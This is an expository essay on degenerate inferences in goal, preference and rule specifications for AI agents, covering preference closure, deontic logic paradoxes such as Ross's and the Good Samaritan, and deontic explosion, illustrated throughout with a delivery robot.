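# Degenerate Inferences in Utility and Preference Specifications for AI Agents

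## What a specification says and what can be inferred from it

A specification is an account of what an artificial agent should pursue, such as a list of goals, a set of rules, a ranking of possible results, a utility function or a reward for training. It is nearly always shorter than the list of situations it has to cover, so its designer relies on inference to extend it from the written cases to those nobody thought of. Sometimes a few sensible statements and ordinary-looking rules imply that most outcomes are equally good, or that every outcome is both good and bad. Such a derivation is a degenerate inference, meaning that it is valid under the assumed rules but erases distinctions that the designer wrote the specification to draw. Logicians of preference and duty, decision theorists, AI planners and machine-learning researchers have each encountered versions of this problem.

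### The basic terms, and a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has three instructions: deliver the parcel, keep the vase in the hallway intact, and stay charged. The robot can succeed or fail at each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. In the outcome names below, a letter marks a success and a dash marks a failure.

| Outcome | Parcel | Vase | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVC | delivered | intact | charged |
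| DV– | delivered | intact | flat |
| D–C | delivered | broken | charged |
| D–– | delivered | broken | flat |
| –VC | undelivered | intact | charged |
| –V– | undelivered | intact | flat |
| ––C | undelivered | broken | charged |
| ––– | undelivered | broken | flat |

An *outcome* is a complete way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the agent's objectives require. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) ask that the set of outcomes distinguish every consequence that the agent cares about and that its actions might affect. Eight outcomes are too few if the owner also cares how late the parcel arrives.

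A *proposition* is the set of outcomes in which a given statement is true. "The parcel arrives" is the set of four outcomes that begin with D, and "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks" is a set of six. Designers mostly write about propositions, but the robot ends up in a single outcome, and much of the trouble comes from moving between propositions and outcomes.

A *preference relation* compares outcomes by whether one is at least as good as another. Two outcomes tie when each is at least as good as the other, and the preference is strict when only one is, as with DVC over D–C. Decision theorists usually assume that the relation is complete (it compares every pair) and transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). An agent that strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x may pay repeatedly to trade each outcome for the one it prefers, only to return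 to where it started, which is called a "money pump".

A *utility function* assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. If the robot gets 10 for delivery, 6 for the vase and 3 for the battery, DVC scores 19, –VC scores 9 and ––– scores 0. When only the order matters, any other numbers in the same order work equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the numbers matter too. An even chance of DVC or ––– averages 9.5, which is better than the 9 from a guaranteed –VC. Taking the square root of every score keeps the eight outcomes in the same order, but the gamble then averages about 2.2, which is worse than the guaranteed 3.

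A *reward function* instead assigns numbers to steps of behaviour, and the agent learns or computes how to maximise their sum, often discounted so that later steps count for less. The robot might get 10 at handover and lose 6 when the vase breaks. The essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* points out that a utility function can depend on facts about the world that the agent never observes, which does not fit standard reinforcement learning (training by reward). If the vase falls after the robot has left the hallway, the robot's utility drops, but a reward computed from its sensors does not change.

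*Goals* carry the least information. A goal splits outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it gives no basis for choosing between plans when they all achieve it or when none can. Wellman and Doyle's example is a hungry monkey with the goal of having bananas. Outcomes with bananas differ in how long the monkey took to get them, how good they are and whether it slipped on a peel, and many of these outcomes are worse than many without bananas. Wellman and Doyle therefore define goals *ceteris paribus*. A proposition is a goal if making it true, with everything else held equal, never makes the outcome worse.

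### Closure, and why designers need it

*Closure* means taking a set of statements or comparisons and adding everything that follows from it under a stated rule. For example, if DVC is at least as good as DV–, and DV– is at least as good as D––, closure under transitivity adds that DVC is at least as good as D––.

Designers need closure because they cannot list every comparison. Twenty yes-or-no features already produce over a million outcomes and more than five hundred billion pairs. Doyle and Wellman (1994), in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, observe that the outcomes in a planning problem are combinatorially many or infinite, so any usable language must let people state general patterns from which the other comparisons follow.

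Read as ceteris paribus goals, the robot's three instructions directly compare the 12 pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature. Transitivity adds 7 more, so 19 of the 28 pairs are settled. The other 9 stay open, including D–– against –VC, where the goals don't determine whether a delivered parcel is worth a broken vase and a flat battery. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that, in general, independent goals of this kind settle a pair only when one outcome comes from the other by failing some of the goals and changing nothing else. Any other pair can be ranked either way without contradicting the goals, so a designer who wants an answer has to specify something more, for instance that delivery outweighs the battery.

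Closure under entailment is a stronger rule than transitivity. It requires that if an attitude such as intending or wanting applies to one proposition, it also applies to whatever that proposition implies. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, discuss a standard counterexample in which a patient goes to the dentist intending to have a tooth filled and knows that the filling will hurt. Closure under known entailment would imply that the patient intends the pain. They argue that even closure under equivalence, which carries an intention only between propositions true in exactly the same cases, is too strong. Someone who accepts a treatment that works half the time intends to save his teeth with a 50% chance but does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although the two outcomes are equivalent. Khaitovich and Özgün still keep the rules that intending two things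 means intending both together and that nobody rationally intends a thing and its opposite.

The conclusion about the dentist is unwelcome but not degenerate, because the patient still has a reason to go and can still tell a filled tooth from an unfilled one.

### When inference erases the specification

A small change in how we read the robot's instructions causes a real collapse. Suppose "delivery is desirable" means that *every* outcome with the parcel delivered is at least as good as *every* outcome without, and likewise for the vase and the battery. This is the simplest way to extend a comparison of single outcomes to sets of outcomes. We can then compare D–– with DV–, which differ only in the vase.

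1. DV– is at least as good as D––, because the vase is intact in the first and broken in the second.
2. D–– is at least as good as –VC, because the parcel arrives in the first and not in the second.
3. –VC is at least as good as DV–, because the battery is charged in the first and flat in the second.
4. By transitivity, from steps 2 and 3, D–– is at least as good as DV–.

Steps 1 and 4 together imply that the two outcomes tie, so breaking the vase carries no penalty here. The same kind of argument shows that all six outcomes in which some instructions succeed and others fail are tied. Only complete success and complete failure can still rank differently from these six. Doyle and colleagues call the general theorem "No tradeoffs".

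A tie of this sort does more harm than a gap. A later instruction can still rank the nine pairs that the ceteris paribus reading leaves open, but ranking a tied pair would contradict the specification. Doyle and Wellman illustrate this with jobs. If high pay beats low pay and short hours beat long hours in this all-or-nothing sense, then a well-paid job with long hours ties with a badly paid job with short hours, and nobody can consistently add that they prefer the well-paid one.

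Besides producing ties, a degenerate specification can make everything both good and bad, as can happen when goodness and badness both carry over through logical implication. Totals can also be infinite or undefined. A robot that earns 1 for every delivery, forever and without discounting, has an infinite total whether it delivers daily or once a month. If it also loses 1 for every broken vase, and vases keep breaking forever, its total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Conditional rules can permit everything. For example, "whenever the owner is watching, keep the vase intact" forbids nothing in a house where the owner never watches. When a specification is inferred from observed behaviour, the evidence can support opposite values equally. A record of punctual deliveries is equally consistent with a robot that values deliveries and plans well and with one that hates deliveries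 and reliably picks the worst plan by its own values.

A degenerate specification is different from a wrong one. Suppose somebody mistypes the robot's utility function and enters the vase as –6. The robot will then break vases. The specification is bad, but its ranking is complete and transitive, every inference from it is sound, and it gives the robot a definite choice. An engineer can find the mistake by checking which outcome ranks highest, and fix it by correcting the number. With a degenerate specification, there may be no highest outcome, or six of them, and what the robot does may depend on an accident such as the order in which its program lists the options. Each of the three instructions behind the tie is fine by itself, so the repair is to change the rule or the reading that joins them.

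### Good in one respect and good overall

It often makes sense to call something both good and bad, because the two judgements can belong to different rankings and so don't contradict each other. D–C is good with respect to the parcel and bad with respect to the vase. Philosophers call such comparisons partial preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with designs for a building, which one can rank separately by cost, sustainability, looks and fire safety.

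A proposition cannot, however, be both good and bad overall. On a definition that goes back to 1919, a proposition is good if it is better than its negation, and bad if its negation is better than it. Both conditions cannot hold at once because strict preference is asymmetric (if x is better than y, then y is not better than x), which logicians usually treat as part of what "better" means. If a specification implies that some proposition is both good and bad overall, it gives the robot equal reason to bring it about and to prevent it, and therefore no guidance.

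Combining the rankings in each respect into an overall ranking takes extra assumptions, and a careless choice brings the collapse back. One simple method is to declare a tie whenever two respects disagree. Then D–– ties with –VC, and –VC ties with DV–. If ties are transitive, D–– ties with DV–, although DV– is better in one respect and worse in none. Weights, like the 10, 6 and 3 above, avoid this, but using them means assuming that the value of the vase does not depend on what happened to the parcel. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule using only the rankings meets four plausible-looking conditions and always gives a complete and transitive result.

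### Which systems draw the inference

A collapse on paper harms a machine only if the machine, or something built on it, performs the derivation.

A classical planner searches for a sequence of actions whose end state satisfies a goal. It never ranks all the outcomes, so the six-way tie does not come up. But it does split goals into subgoals, and Wellman and Doyle prove that this step is not always valid. Suppose the parcel is a padlock and its key in separate boxes. Delivering both is best, delivering neither is second best, and delivering only one is worst, because either item is useless clutter without the other. "Deliver both" is then a goal, but "deliver the padlock" and "deliver the key" are not. A planner that treats them as separate subgoals may stop after delivering one box.

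A theorem prover is far more exposed because its job is to derive what follows from its premises. If an agent asks it whether an action is permissible and the premises contradict each other, the prover can answer yes for every action. For this reason, designers of agent languages have restricted which consequences count. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, describes GOAL, a programming language in which an agent with a goal also has that goal's logical consequences as goals, except those it already believes to be true. The agent does not combine separate goals, so it can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the cinema without having the impossible goal of being in both places at once. It also never has a tautology as a goal. These restrictions block the worst inferences but still allow some odd ones. For example, a robot with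 the goal of delivering the parcel also has the goal "deliver the parcel or break the vase", unless it already believes that at least one of these has happened.

A policy trained by reward maps observations to actions. It need not contain any statements to which a rule of implication could apply, so purely logical collapses do not affect it. It can still go wrong because of how rewards add up, for instance when repeating a loop of behaviour earns more than finishing the job.

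Language models are harder to classify because they draw inferences in some wordings but not in others. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested models on 640 problems about obligation and permission. The models mostly followed valid patterns, but even the best were often inconsistent on the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted", which a model should accept if and only if it accepts the inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory".

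The evidence on whether the models' preferences form one ranking is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to seven models' choices among religions, animals, countries and policies, and the fit predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. In a more demanding test, *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most choiceworthy, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model that ranks consistently should pick the statement at least as often each time it improves. GPT-5.4 did so in 41.3% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 58.6% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did so in 74.3% with reasoning. This measure is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Even so, a ranking that predicts choices within a fixed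 list evidently may not hold when the items on it change. Random variation in the answers does not seem to explain all the inconsistency either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found larger violations of transitivity in one open model, gpt-oss-20b, than would be expected from any single ranking plus noise.

A model that does not reliably close its own preferences has some protection from collapse, but loses it when another program closes them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied agents that ask a language model how much a person would pay for various items, estimate a utility function from the replies and act on it. Across six models, they found that replies about flights, apartments and hotels showed large and persistent departures from what any single utility function could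 produce. The program that acts on the estimate still treats it as a complete and transitive ranking.

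## Treating goodness as inherited through logical implication

A program that closes a set of value judgements needs a rule for extending them, and logical implication is an obvious basis for one. Under *upward closure*, whatever a good proposition implies is also good, and whatever a bad proposition implies is also bad. Under *downward closure*, whatever implies a good proposition is good, and whatever implies a bad one is bad. A proposition is a set of outcomes, and it implies every set that contains it. Upward closure therefore extends judgements from specific propositions to vaguer ones, and downward closure does the reverse.

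### One good proposition and one bad one

Suppose the delivery robot's specification contains only two overall judgements, that "the parcel arrives" is good and that "the vase breaks" is bad. Upward closure alone then gives a contradiction in two steps.

1. "The parcel arrives" implies "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks", so the disjunction is good.
2. "The vase breaks" implies the same disjunction, so it is also bad.

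The same argument works for any proposition that follows from both starting points, including every tautology (a statement true in all outcomes, such as "the parcel arrives or it doesn't").

Under downward closure alone, the conjunction "the parcel arrives and the vase breaks" is both good and bad. It is good because it implies that the parcel arrives, and bad because it implies that the vase breaks. The single outcomes D–C and D–– also imply both statements, so each of them is both good and bad.

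With both rules together, one good proposition is enough to make everything good.

1. "The parcel arrives" implies a tautology, so by upward closure the tautology is good.
2. Every proposition implies the tautology, so by downward closure every proposition is good.

Starting from "the vase breaks", the same two steps make every proposition bad. Banning tautologies from the language would not help, because a chain of ordinary statements produces the same result. If "the parcel arrives" is good, downward closure makes "the parcel arrives and the vase stays intact" good, and upward closure then makes "the vase stays intact" good. Another downward step makes "the vase stays intact and the parcel does not arrive" good, and a last upward step makes "the parcel does not arrive" good.

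The robot's eight outcomes form 2⁸ = 256 propositions, few enough to count the degenerate inferences. The table also covers the mixed cases, in which goodness is inherited in one direction of implication and badness in the other.

| Goodness inherited | Badness inherited | Propositions both good and bad | Number out of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| upward | upward | those that both starting propositions imply, such as "delivered or broken" and the tautology | 4 |
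| downward | downward | those that imply both, such as "delivered and broken", D–C, D–– and the contradiction | 4 |
| both ways | both ways | all | 256 |
| upward | downward | none, unless the good starting proposition implies the bad one | 0 |
| downward | upward | none, unless the bad starting proposition implies the good one | 0 |

The first two rows have the same count, but upward closure spoils only vague propositions, each covering at least six of the eight outcomes. Downward closure spoils two of the outcomes in which the robot could end up, and gives no useful guidance on whether either is worth bringing about.

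### Why both rules look reasonable

Upward closure applies both to the preconditions of a goal, which are sensible to want, and to statements that are merely weaker than the goal, because logical implication does not distinguish between them. If the customer lives on the third floor, "the robot delivers the parcel on the third floor" implies "the robot reaches the third floor", and a robot that aims to deliver the parcel should also aim to reach that floor. But delivery also implies "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks", which is not a step towards delivering the parcel.

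Downward closure resembles wanting a means to an end. Delivering by lift is one way of delivering, so if delivery is good, delivery by lift seems good too. But delivering by a route straight through the vase is also a way of delivering, so it counts as equally good under the same rule. The inference does not account for whatever else the chosen way involves.

A person planning a delivery uses both kinds of reasoning all the time, but also checks the results against everything else that matters. The closure rules apply the same reasoning without this check.

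### Subgoals in planning

AI planners use the two rules whenever they split a goal. In AND/OR search, a planner tries to achieve every part of a conjunction, but picks one part of a disjunction to achieve. Going from "p and q" to the subgoal p is an upward step, because "p and q" implies p. Going from "p or q" to p is a downward step, because p implies "p or q".

Such a planner splits only the goal it has and must still satisfy all of it, so it does not end up with everything as a goal. But it can still do damage. "The parcel arrives" is logically equivalent to "(the parcel arrives or the vase breaks) and (the parcel arrives or the vase stays intact)". Suppose the planner rewrites its goal this way and chooses to satisfy the first conjunct by breaking the vase. It can then satisfy the second conjunct only by delivering the parcel. The robot therefore delivers the parcel but breaks a vase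 unnecessarily.

Wellman and Doyle examined which of these steps their ceteris paribus definition of a goal supports. The definition depends on a *framing*, a choice of features for describing outcomes, because the framing settles what "everything else equal" holds fixed. Their Proposition 4 starts from a goal p in some framing and any other proposition q that is also a feature of that framing. It has two parts:

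- "p and q" is a goal in the framing whose features are "p and q", "neither p nor q", q, and the remaining features.
- "p or q" is a goal in the framing whose features are "p or q", "not both p and q", q, and the remaining features.

Nothing in the proposition requires q to be desirable. Let p be "the parcel arrives" and q "the vase breaks". By the first part, "the parcel arrives and the vase breaks" is a goal. This makes sense, despite looking absurd, because the new framing holds the state of the vase fixed. If the vase is intact, the conjunction is false whether or not the parcel arrives, so there is nothing to compare. If the vase is broken, the conjunction is true exactly when the parcel arrives. The only comparisons are therefore D–C against ––C and D–– against –––, and delivery is better in both. The "goal" amounts to delivering the parcel given that the vase breaks.

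A similar check explains how "the parcel arrives or the vase breaks" can be both good and bad without contradiction, because the two judgements compare different pairs of outcomes. If the framing keeps the vase intact, making the disjunction true means delivering the parcel, which is an improvement. If the framing keeps the parcel undelivered, it means breaking the vase, which is a loss. A program that stores "good" and "bad" without the framings loses this distinction, so it reaches the contradiction again.

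The converses of both parts are invalid, so splitting a goal is not safe in general. The padlock and key from the previous section are a counterexample for conjunctions, since delivering both is a goal but delivering either is not. For disjunctions, suppose the robot should announce itself by ringing or knocking, and that doing both annoys the customer but is still better than doing neither. Then "ring or knock" is a goal, but "ring" is not, because ringing makes things worse if the robot has already knocked.

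Wellman and Doyle attribute the failure to effects that a subgoal has besides contributing to the compound goal. Even combining goals is safe only in the right framing. Two propositions can both be goals in a framing that allows every combination of features, while their conjunction is not a goal in some other framing. A designer who wants to split goals freely therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the preference for each part does not depend on whether the other part holds.

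### Defining bad as the negation of something good

Standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, follows the fourth row of the table, with goodness going up and badness going down. Deontic logic usually takes "obligatory" as its basic notion and defines the others from it. A proposition is impermissible if its negation is obligatory, and permissible if its negation is not obligatory.

McNamara's *Deontic Logic* shows how the standard system yields upward closure for obligation, which logicians call *inheritance*. The derivation assumes that every theorem of the logic is obligatory, and that if both "if p then q" and p are obligatory, so is q. Suppose p logically implies q. Then "if p then q" is a theorem and therefore obligatory, so if p is obligatory, q is too. The first assumption also makes every tautology obligatory, which hardly anyone believes for its own sake. McNamara describes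 this assumption as mostly a convenience that lets logicians reuse a well-studied kind of logic.

A proposition is impermissible when its negation is obligatory, so whatever implies an impermissible proposition is also impermissible. If q implies p, then not-p implies not-q, so if not-p is obligatory, not-q is obligatory too. The standard system has an axiom that prevents a proposition and its negation from both being obligatory, so no proposition can be both obligatory and impermissible.

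The result is easy to verify in terms of outcomes, at least one of which we assume is acceptable. A proposition is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable outcomes and impermissible if it is true in none of them. If the owner requires delivery and an intact vase, the acceptable outcomes are DVC and DV–. Of the 256 propositions, the 64 that are true in both outcomes are obligatory, the 64 that are true in neither are impermissible, and the other 128 are optional. No proposition is in two classes. For example, "delivered or broken" is obligatory, while "delivered and broken" is impermissible.

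This protection holds only while the requirements can all be met together, since conflicting obligations leave no acceptable outcome. It also has a price even when they don't conflict. Badness no longer spreads to what a bad proposition implies, which is no great loss, but goodness no longer spreads to the ways of achieving a good thing. Delivery by lift is merely permissible, and so is delivery by the stairs, so the robot needs some further basis for choosing between them. (Judging a proposition by the average value of its outcomes is another possible repair, and it gives up both closures.)

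### Ross's paradox

Even when inheritance leads to no contradiction, it has consequences that many people reject. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross objected that the command to post a letter does not seem to yield the command to post it or burn it. The same puzzle arises for "ought", because posting the letter implies posting it or burning it. By inheritance, if you ought to post the letter, then you ought to post it or burn it, which sounds like permission to burn it.

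One response is that the inference is valid and the conclusion true, but misleading to assert. Von Fintel takes this view in *The best we can (expect to) get?* (2012), where he defends the standard semantics, on which "you ought to do p" means that p holds in all the best of the available possibilities. If you ought to post the letter, then you post it in all the best possibilities, so it is trivially true in all of them that you post it or burn it, although you burn it in none of them.

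On von Fintel's account, we hear a permission to burn the letter because we assume that speakers are helpful. A helpful speaker who knew that you ought to post the letter would have said only that, so we infer that either option would do. Philosophers of language call such an inference an *implicature*, something a remark suggests without logically implying it. For example, "John ate some of the cookies" suggests that he left a few, but it is also true if he ate them all.

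Implicatures can usually be withdrawn, and they tend to vanish when the sentence is negated. Von Fintel argues that the implied permission to choose either option behaves the same way. If someone asks whether John ought to wear a tie or a scarf to an interview, one can withdraw the permission by answering that he certainly should, and that in fact he ought to wear a tie. "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" means that neither is required. If a free choice between the two were part of the meaning of "have to", the negated sentence could also be true when you must wear a tie and have no choice, but it is very hard to read it that way.

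He also argues directly for inheritance. It makes no sense to tell party guests that they don't have to bring alcohol but do have to bring wine. Inheritance explains why, since bringing wine implies bringing alcohol, and so if the wine is obligatory, the alcohol is too.

The other response is that inheritance fails. Dowell (2025), in *Deontic Modal Expressions*, reports that many researchers think Ross's paradox and similar puzzles require changes to the standard semantics, and cites work by Cariani, Lassiter and Starr. Another proposal, from Aloni, builds the free choice into the meaning of the sentence. "You ought to do p or q" is then true only if at least one of p and q is true in every best possibility and each is true in some best possibility. On this reading, "You ought to post the letter or burn it" is false. Ross later attributed the problem to the word "or", arguing in *Directives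 and Norms* (1968) that disjunction inside a directive differs from disjunction in an ordinary statement.

Von Fintel objects that merely dropping the rule explains why the inference fails but not why people hear the conclusion as a permission. This seems right, but some of the examples used against inheritance don't involve "or", and those are harder to explain by implicature.

The best-known counterexample is Jackson and Pargetter's Professor Procrastinate, from 1986. It would be best for him to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting off the review and never write it, which is the worst result. So it seems true that he ought to accept and write, and false that he ought to accept, even though accepting and writing implies accepting. Asher has a similar case about hoping, in which Nicholas would love a free trip on the Concorde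 but does not want a trip on the Concorde, because no free trips exist.

Von Fintel thinks both examples change the context halfway through. When we judge that Procrastinate ought not to accept, we treat his laziness as fixed and ignore the possibility that he writes the review. When we judge that he ought to accept and write, we consider that possibility again. As evidence, he points out that the two judgements sound bad together, as in "Procrastinate ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept".

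In March 2026 the philosopher Eliot Watkins published a counterexample that depends on ignorance instead of weakness of will. A machine has 100 buttons, and each push costs €1. One button pays €10, but you don't know which. Plausibly you ought to push the right button, which would leave you €9 ahead. Pushing the right button implies pushing a button, but pushing one at random loses you 90 cents on average, so it seems you ought not to push a button.

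Schlenker (2026), in *Defusing Watkins’ Paradox for the semantics of deontic modals*, replies that "I ought to push a button" has two readings. On the first, there is at least one way of pushing a button that I ought to take, which is true and follows from "I ought to push the right button". On the second, I ought to push a button in every way relevant to the discussion, which is false but does not follow. Schlenker argues that someone deciding what to do naturally hears the second, because only that reading implies that they ought to push any particular button.

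Under this reply the rule holds, but the conclusion it licenses is no use for deciding what to do. Much the same is true of the defence of Ross's inference, since "post it or burn it" is true only as a description of the best possibilities. For the design of an agent, this limitation matters more than whether English "ought" obeys inheritance. A robot that keeps the original requirement to post the letter can safely derive the weaker one, because burning the letter still violates the original. If a planning program passes only "post the letter or burn it" to the program that controls the arm, the arm can comply by burning the letter.

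Abandoning inheritance has a drawback too. Danielsson (2008) observes in *Alf Ross igen* that without it, little remains of the logic with which Georg Henrik von Wright launched the modern field in 1951. He suggests that this may be why so many people have worked so hard to show that something so odd is not odd.

### The dentist and the Good Samaritan

Upward closure produces the *side-effect problem* when applied to goals. *Pro-attitudes* (1994), part of a survey of agent theories, traces the problem to the way researchers adapted the logic of possible worlds. They take the worlds where the agent's goals have come true and count whatever holds in all of them as a goal. If pain is unavoidable for the dentist's patient from the previous section, it occurs in every such world and so counts as one of the patient's goals. The survey compares this with a familiar problem about belief, in which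 the same kind of model makes an agent believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

The mistake shows in an agent's behaviour when the side effect doesn't occur. If the anaesthetic works perfectly, the patient goes home happy, but an agent that had the pain as a goal would still have an unmet goal. Similarly, every route to the customer's door might switch on a light that wakes the dog. If the bulb has failed, a robot whose goals include waking the dog may look for another way to wake it.

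Excluding the pain of a filling from a patient's goals requires more information than a set of outcomes contains, because the set of worlds in which the patient gets the filling is the same whether the pain is a goal or a nuisance. Some researchers have modified the possible-worlds model to make this distinction, and Khaitovich and Özgün give up even closure under equivalence.

In the *Good Samaritan paradox*, upward closure implies that something that has already gone wrong ought to be the case. In the version in *The limitations of Standard Deontic Logic*, Peter is the victim of a robbery and somebody ought to help him. If we put the whole description inside the obligation, it ought to be the case that Peter is a robbery victim and gets help. Being a robbery victim and getting help implies being a robbery victim, so by inheritance Peter ought to be one. Uzquiano, in *Deontic Logic*, identifies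 the general step as inferring an obligation to bring about q from an obligation to bring about "p and q".

A cleaning instruction causes the same problem for the delivery robot. Suppose the robot ought to keep the vase intact and also ought to sweep up the vase it has broken. If the second instruction means that "the vase is broken and the robot sweeps it up" is obligatory, inheritance makes "the vase is broken" obligatory too, but the first instruction makes it impermissible. The two sensible instructions now conflict, so defining bad as the negation of something good does not protect this specification.

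The usual repair is to treat Peter's robbery as a given fact and apply "ought" only to helping him. Von Fintel describes how the standard semantics can do this with an "if" clause, which narrows the possibilities under consideration before we pick out the best ones. "If the vase is broken, the robot ought to sweep it up" is then about the best of the possibilities in which the vase is broken, and it does not imply that a broken vase is better than an intact one.

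Within that narrowed set, "the vase is broken" holds in all the best possibilities, so it still counts as obligatory, just as a tautology always does. This is harmless if the program treats the breakage as a circumstance and never as a task. The designer therefore has to mark which parts of each instruction describe the situation and which parts the robot should bring about, because a sentence like "sweep up the broken vase" contains both without distinguishing them.

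## Conflicting requirements and the derivation of everything

The cleaning instruction in the previous section made a broken vase both obligatory and impermissible. Under ordinary rules of inference, two requirements that conflict over one thing make everything obligatory and everything forbidden, including things that neither requirement mentions. Delivering the parcel, for example, also becomes both obligatory and forbidden.

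### From a contradiction to any conclusion

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this the *principle of explosion*, and the French philosopher William of Soissons gave the first proof of it in the twelfth century. If the robot uses classical logic and its database contains both "the lift works" and "the lift does not work", it can derive any statement.

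1. The lift works, so the lift works or the customer is at home. A disjunction is true if either part is true (*disjunction introduction*).
2. The lift does not work, so the customer is at home. If one part of a true disjunction is false, the other part must be true (*disjunctive syllogism*).

The same two steps prove that the customer is out. A contradiction is true in no outcome, so it corresponds to the empty set of outcomes. The empty set is a subset of every set, so a contradiction implies every proposition.

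Two conflicting obligations do not by themselves form a contradiction of this kind. A rulebook can contain both "the vase ought to be intact" and "the vase ought to be broken", and neither is the negation of the other. Two further rules produce such a contradiction from them. Let p be the disputed proposition and q any proposition.

1. The specification makes p obligatory and also makes not-p obligatory.
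2. "p and not-p" is obligatory, by *aggregation*, the rule that two separate obligations add up to an obligation to do both.
3. "p and not-p" implies q, by the principle of explosion.
4. q is therefore obligatory too, by inheritance from step 2.
5. Steps 3 and 4 work equally well for not-q, so not-q is obligatory and q is impermissible.

This is *deontic explosion*. If p is "the vase is intact", all 256 propositions about the robot's eight outcomes become both obligatory and impermissible. The test from the previous section gives the same result, because when no outcome is acceptable, every proposition is trivially true in all acceptable outcomes.

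A single impossible instruction has the same effect, even without aggregation. If somebody tells the robot to sweep up the pieces and leave them where they are, steps 3 to 5 apply immediately.

### Why the standard system excludes conflicts

The axiom of standard deontic logic that rules out such conflicts is usually called D. It suits the system's intended purpose, which was to describe what someone ought to do all things considered. The philosopher W. D. Ross contrasted this with *prima facie* duties, such as keeping a promise or helping someone in need, which can easily conflict.

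In a chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues (2013), Lou Goble describes Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also has to attend a committee meeting then. He gives two arguments that the usual principles make her situation impossible. In the first, Ada ought to do both by aggregation, and if "ought" implies "can", she can do both, which is false. In the second, going to the circus rules out the meeting, so by inheritance she ought not to attend the meeting. But she also ought to attend it, and axiom D does not allow both obligations.

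People can still write conflicting rules when the logic includes axiom D. If a rulebook requires both p and not-p, a program that uses axiom D derives that not-p is both obligatory and not obligatory. Any statement follows from this ordinary contradiction, so the robot can "prove" any factual claim as well as any duty, including that the customer is at home.

Removing axiom D is not enough either. In 1962 E. J. Lemmon suggested accepting conflicts by giving up "ought implies can", which in this system also means giving up D. Goble points out that this makes conflicts consistent, but that aggregation and inheritance still make everything obligatory. Any repair has to weaken one of those two rules or the underlying logic, or restrict the requirements to which the rules apply.

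### Three rules for one delivery

Suppose the customer lives upstairs and the robot has rules from three people. The owner requires it to use the lift or the stairs (the *delivery rule*), the building manager forbids the lift (the *lift ban*), and the insurer forbids the stairs (the *stairs ban*). The robot can follow any two of these rules, but not all three.

The agent has four possible routes: the lift only, the stairs only, both (changing halfway) or neither. Each set of these routes is a proposition, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions. Aggregation and inheritance together make all 16 obligatory, along with breaking the vase.

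A repair should prevent this without blocking useful reasoning. For instance, before the insurer gets involved, the delivery rule and the lift ban together should oblige the robot to take the stairs. Deontic logicians usually illustrate this inference with Smith, who ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and ought not to fight. It seems obvious that he ought to perform alternative service.

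#### Refusing to combine obligations

In 1973 Bas van Fraassen discussed an account on which an agent ought to do whatever is necessary to follow any one rule, but has no general duty to follow several rules together. The account keeps inheritance but drops aggregation. It makes sense when rules come from different people. The owner, the manager and the insurer each want something feasible from the robot, even if it can't satisfy all three.

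For the robot, this leaves 7 of the 16 propositions obligatory, namely the three rules and their weaker consequences, such as "don't use both the lift and the stairs". Breaking the vase is no longer obligatory. But even without the stairs ban, the robot cannot derive "take the stairs" from the delivery rule and the lift ban, because neither rule implies it alone. John Horty made this objection with the Smith example, and van Fraassen had already raised the worry himself.

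Goble shows that the obvious compromise, combining obligations only when the agent can fulfil them together, brings the explosion back. The derivation for the robot goes as follows.

1. The delivery rule and the lift ban are compatible, so they combine, and by inheritance "take the stairs" is obligatory. The stairs ban makes "don't take the stairs" obligatory.
2. By inheritance, "take the stairs or break the vase" and "don't take the stairs or break the vase" are both obligatory.
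3. The robot can satisfy both disjunctions at once, by breaking the vase. They are therefore compatible and may be combined.
4. The combination is equivalent to "break the vase", because whichever way the robot goes, one of the disjunctions is true only if the vase breaks.

Everything possible is therefore obligatory, and the culprit is again the "or break the vase" that inheritance attaches to a sensible instruction.

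*Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, 2010) presents a more careful compromise. Its logic gives the same results as standard deontic logic when the obligations are consistent, and otherwise combines them "as much as possible". The Smith inference therefore works in the normal case. However, adding a rule can remove an earlier conclusion, so the robot has to recheck its earlier inferences after each addition.

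#### Choosing among consistent sets of rules

Another approach keeps both rules of inference but applies them only to consistent parts of the rulebook. A *maximal consistent subset* is a set of rules that the agent can follow together, but could not if any other rule from the rulebook were added. The robot's rulebook has three such sets.

| Rules followed | Rule broken | Route |
|---|---|---|
| delivery rule, lift ban | stairs ban | stairs only |
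| delivery rule, stairs ban | lift ban | lift only |
| lift ban, stairs ban | delivery rule | neither |

We still need a rule for reading obligations off the table. If a proposition is obligatory when it follows from at least one set, the robot ought to take only the stairs, ought to take only the lift, and ought to take neither. This rule does not oblige it to break the vase, but it makes 14 of the 16 propositions about its route obligatory.

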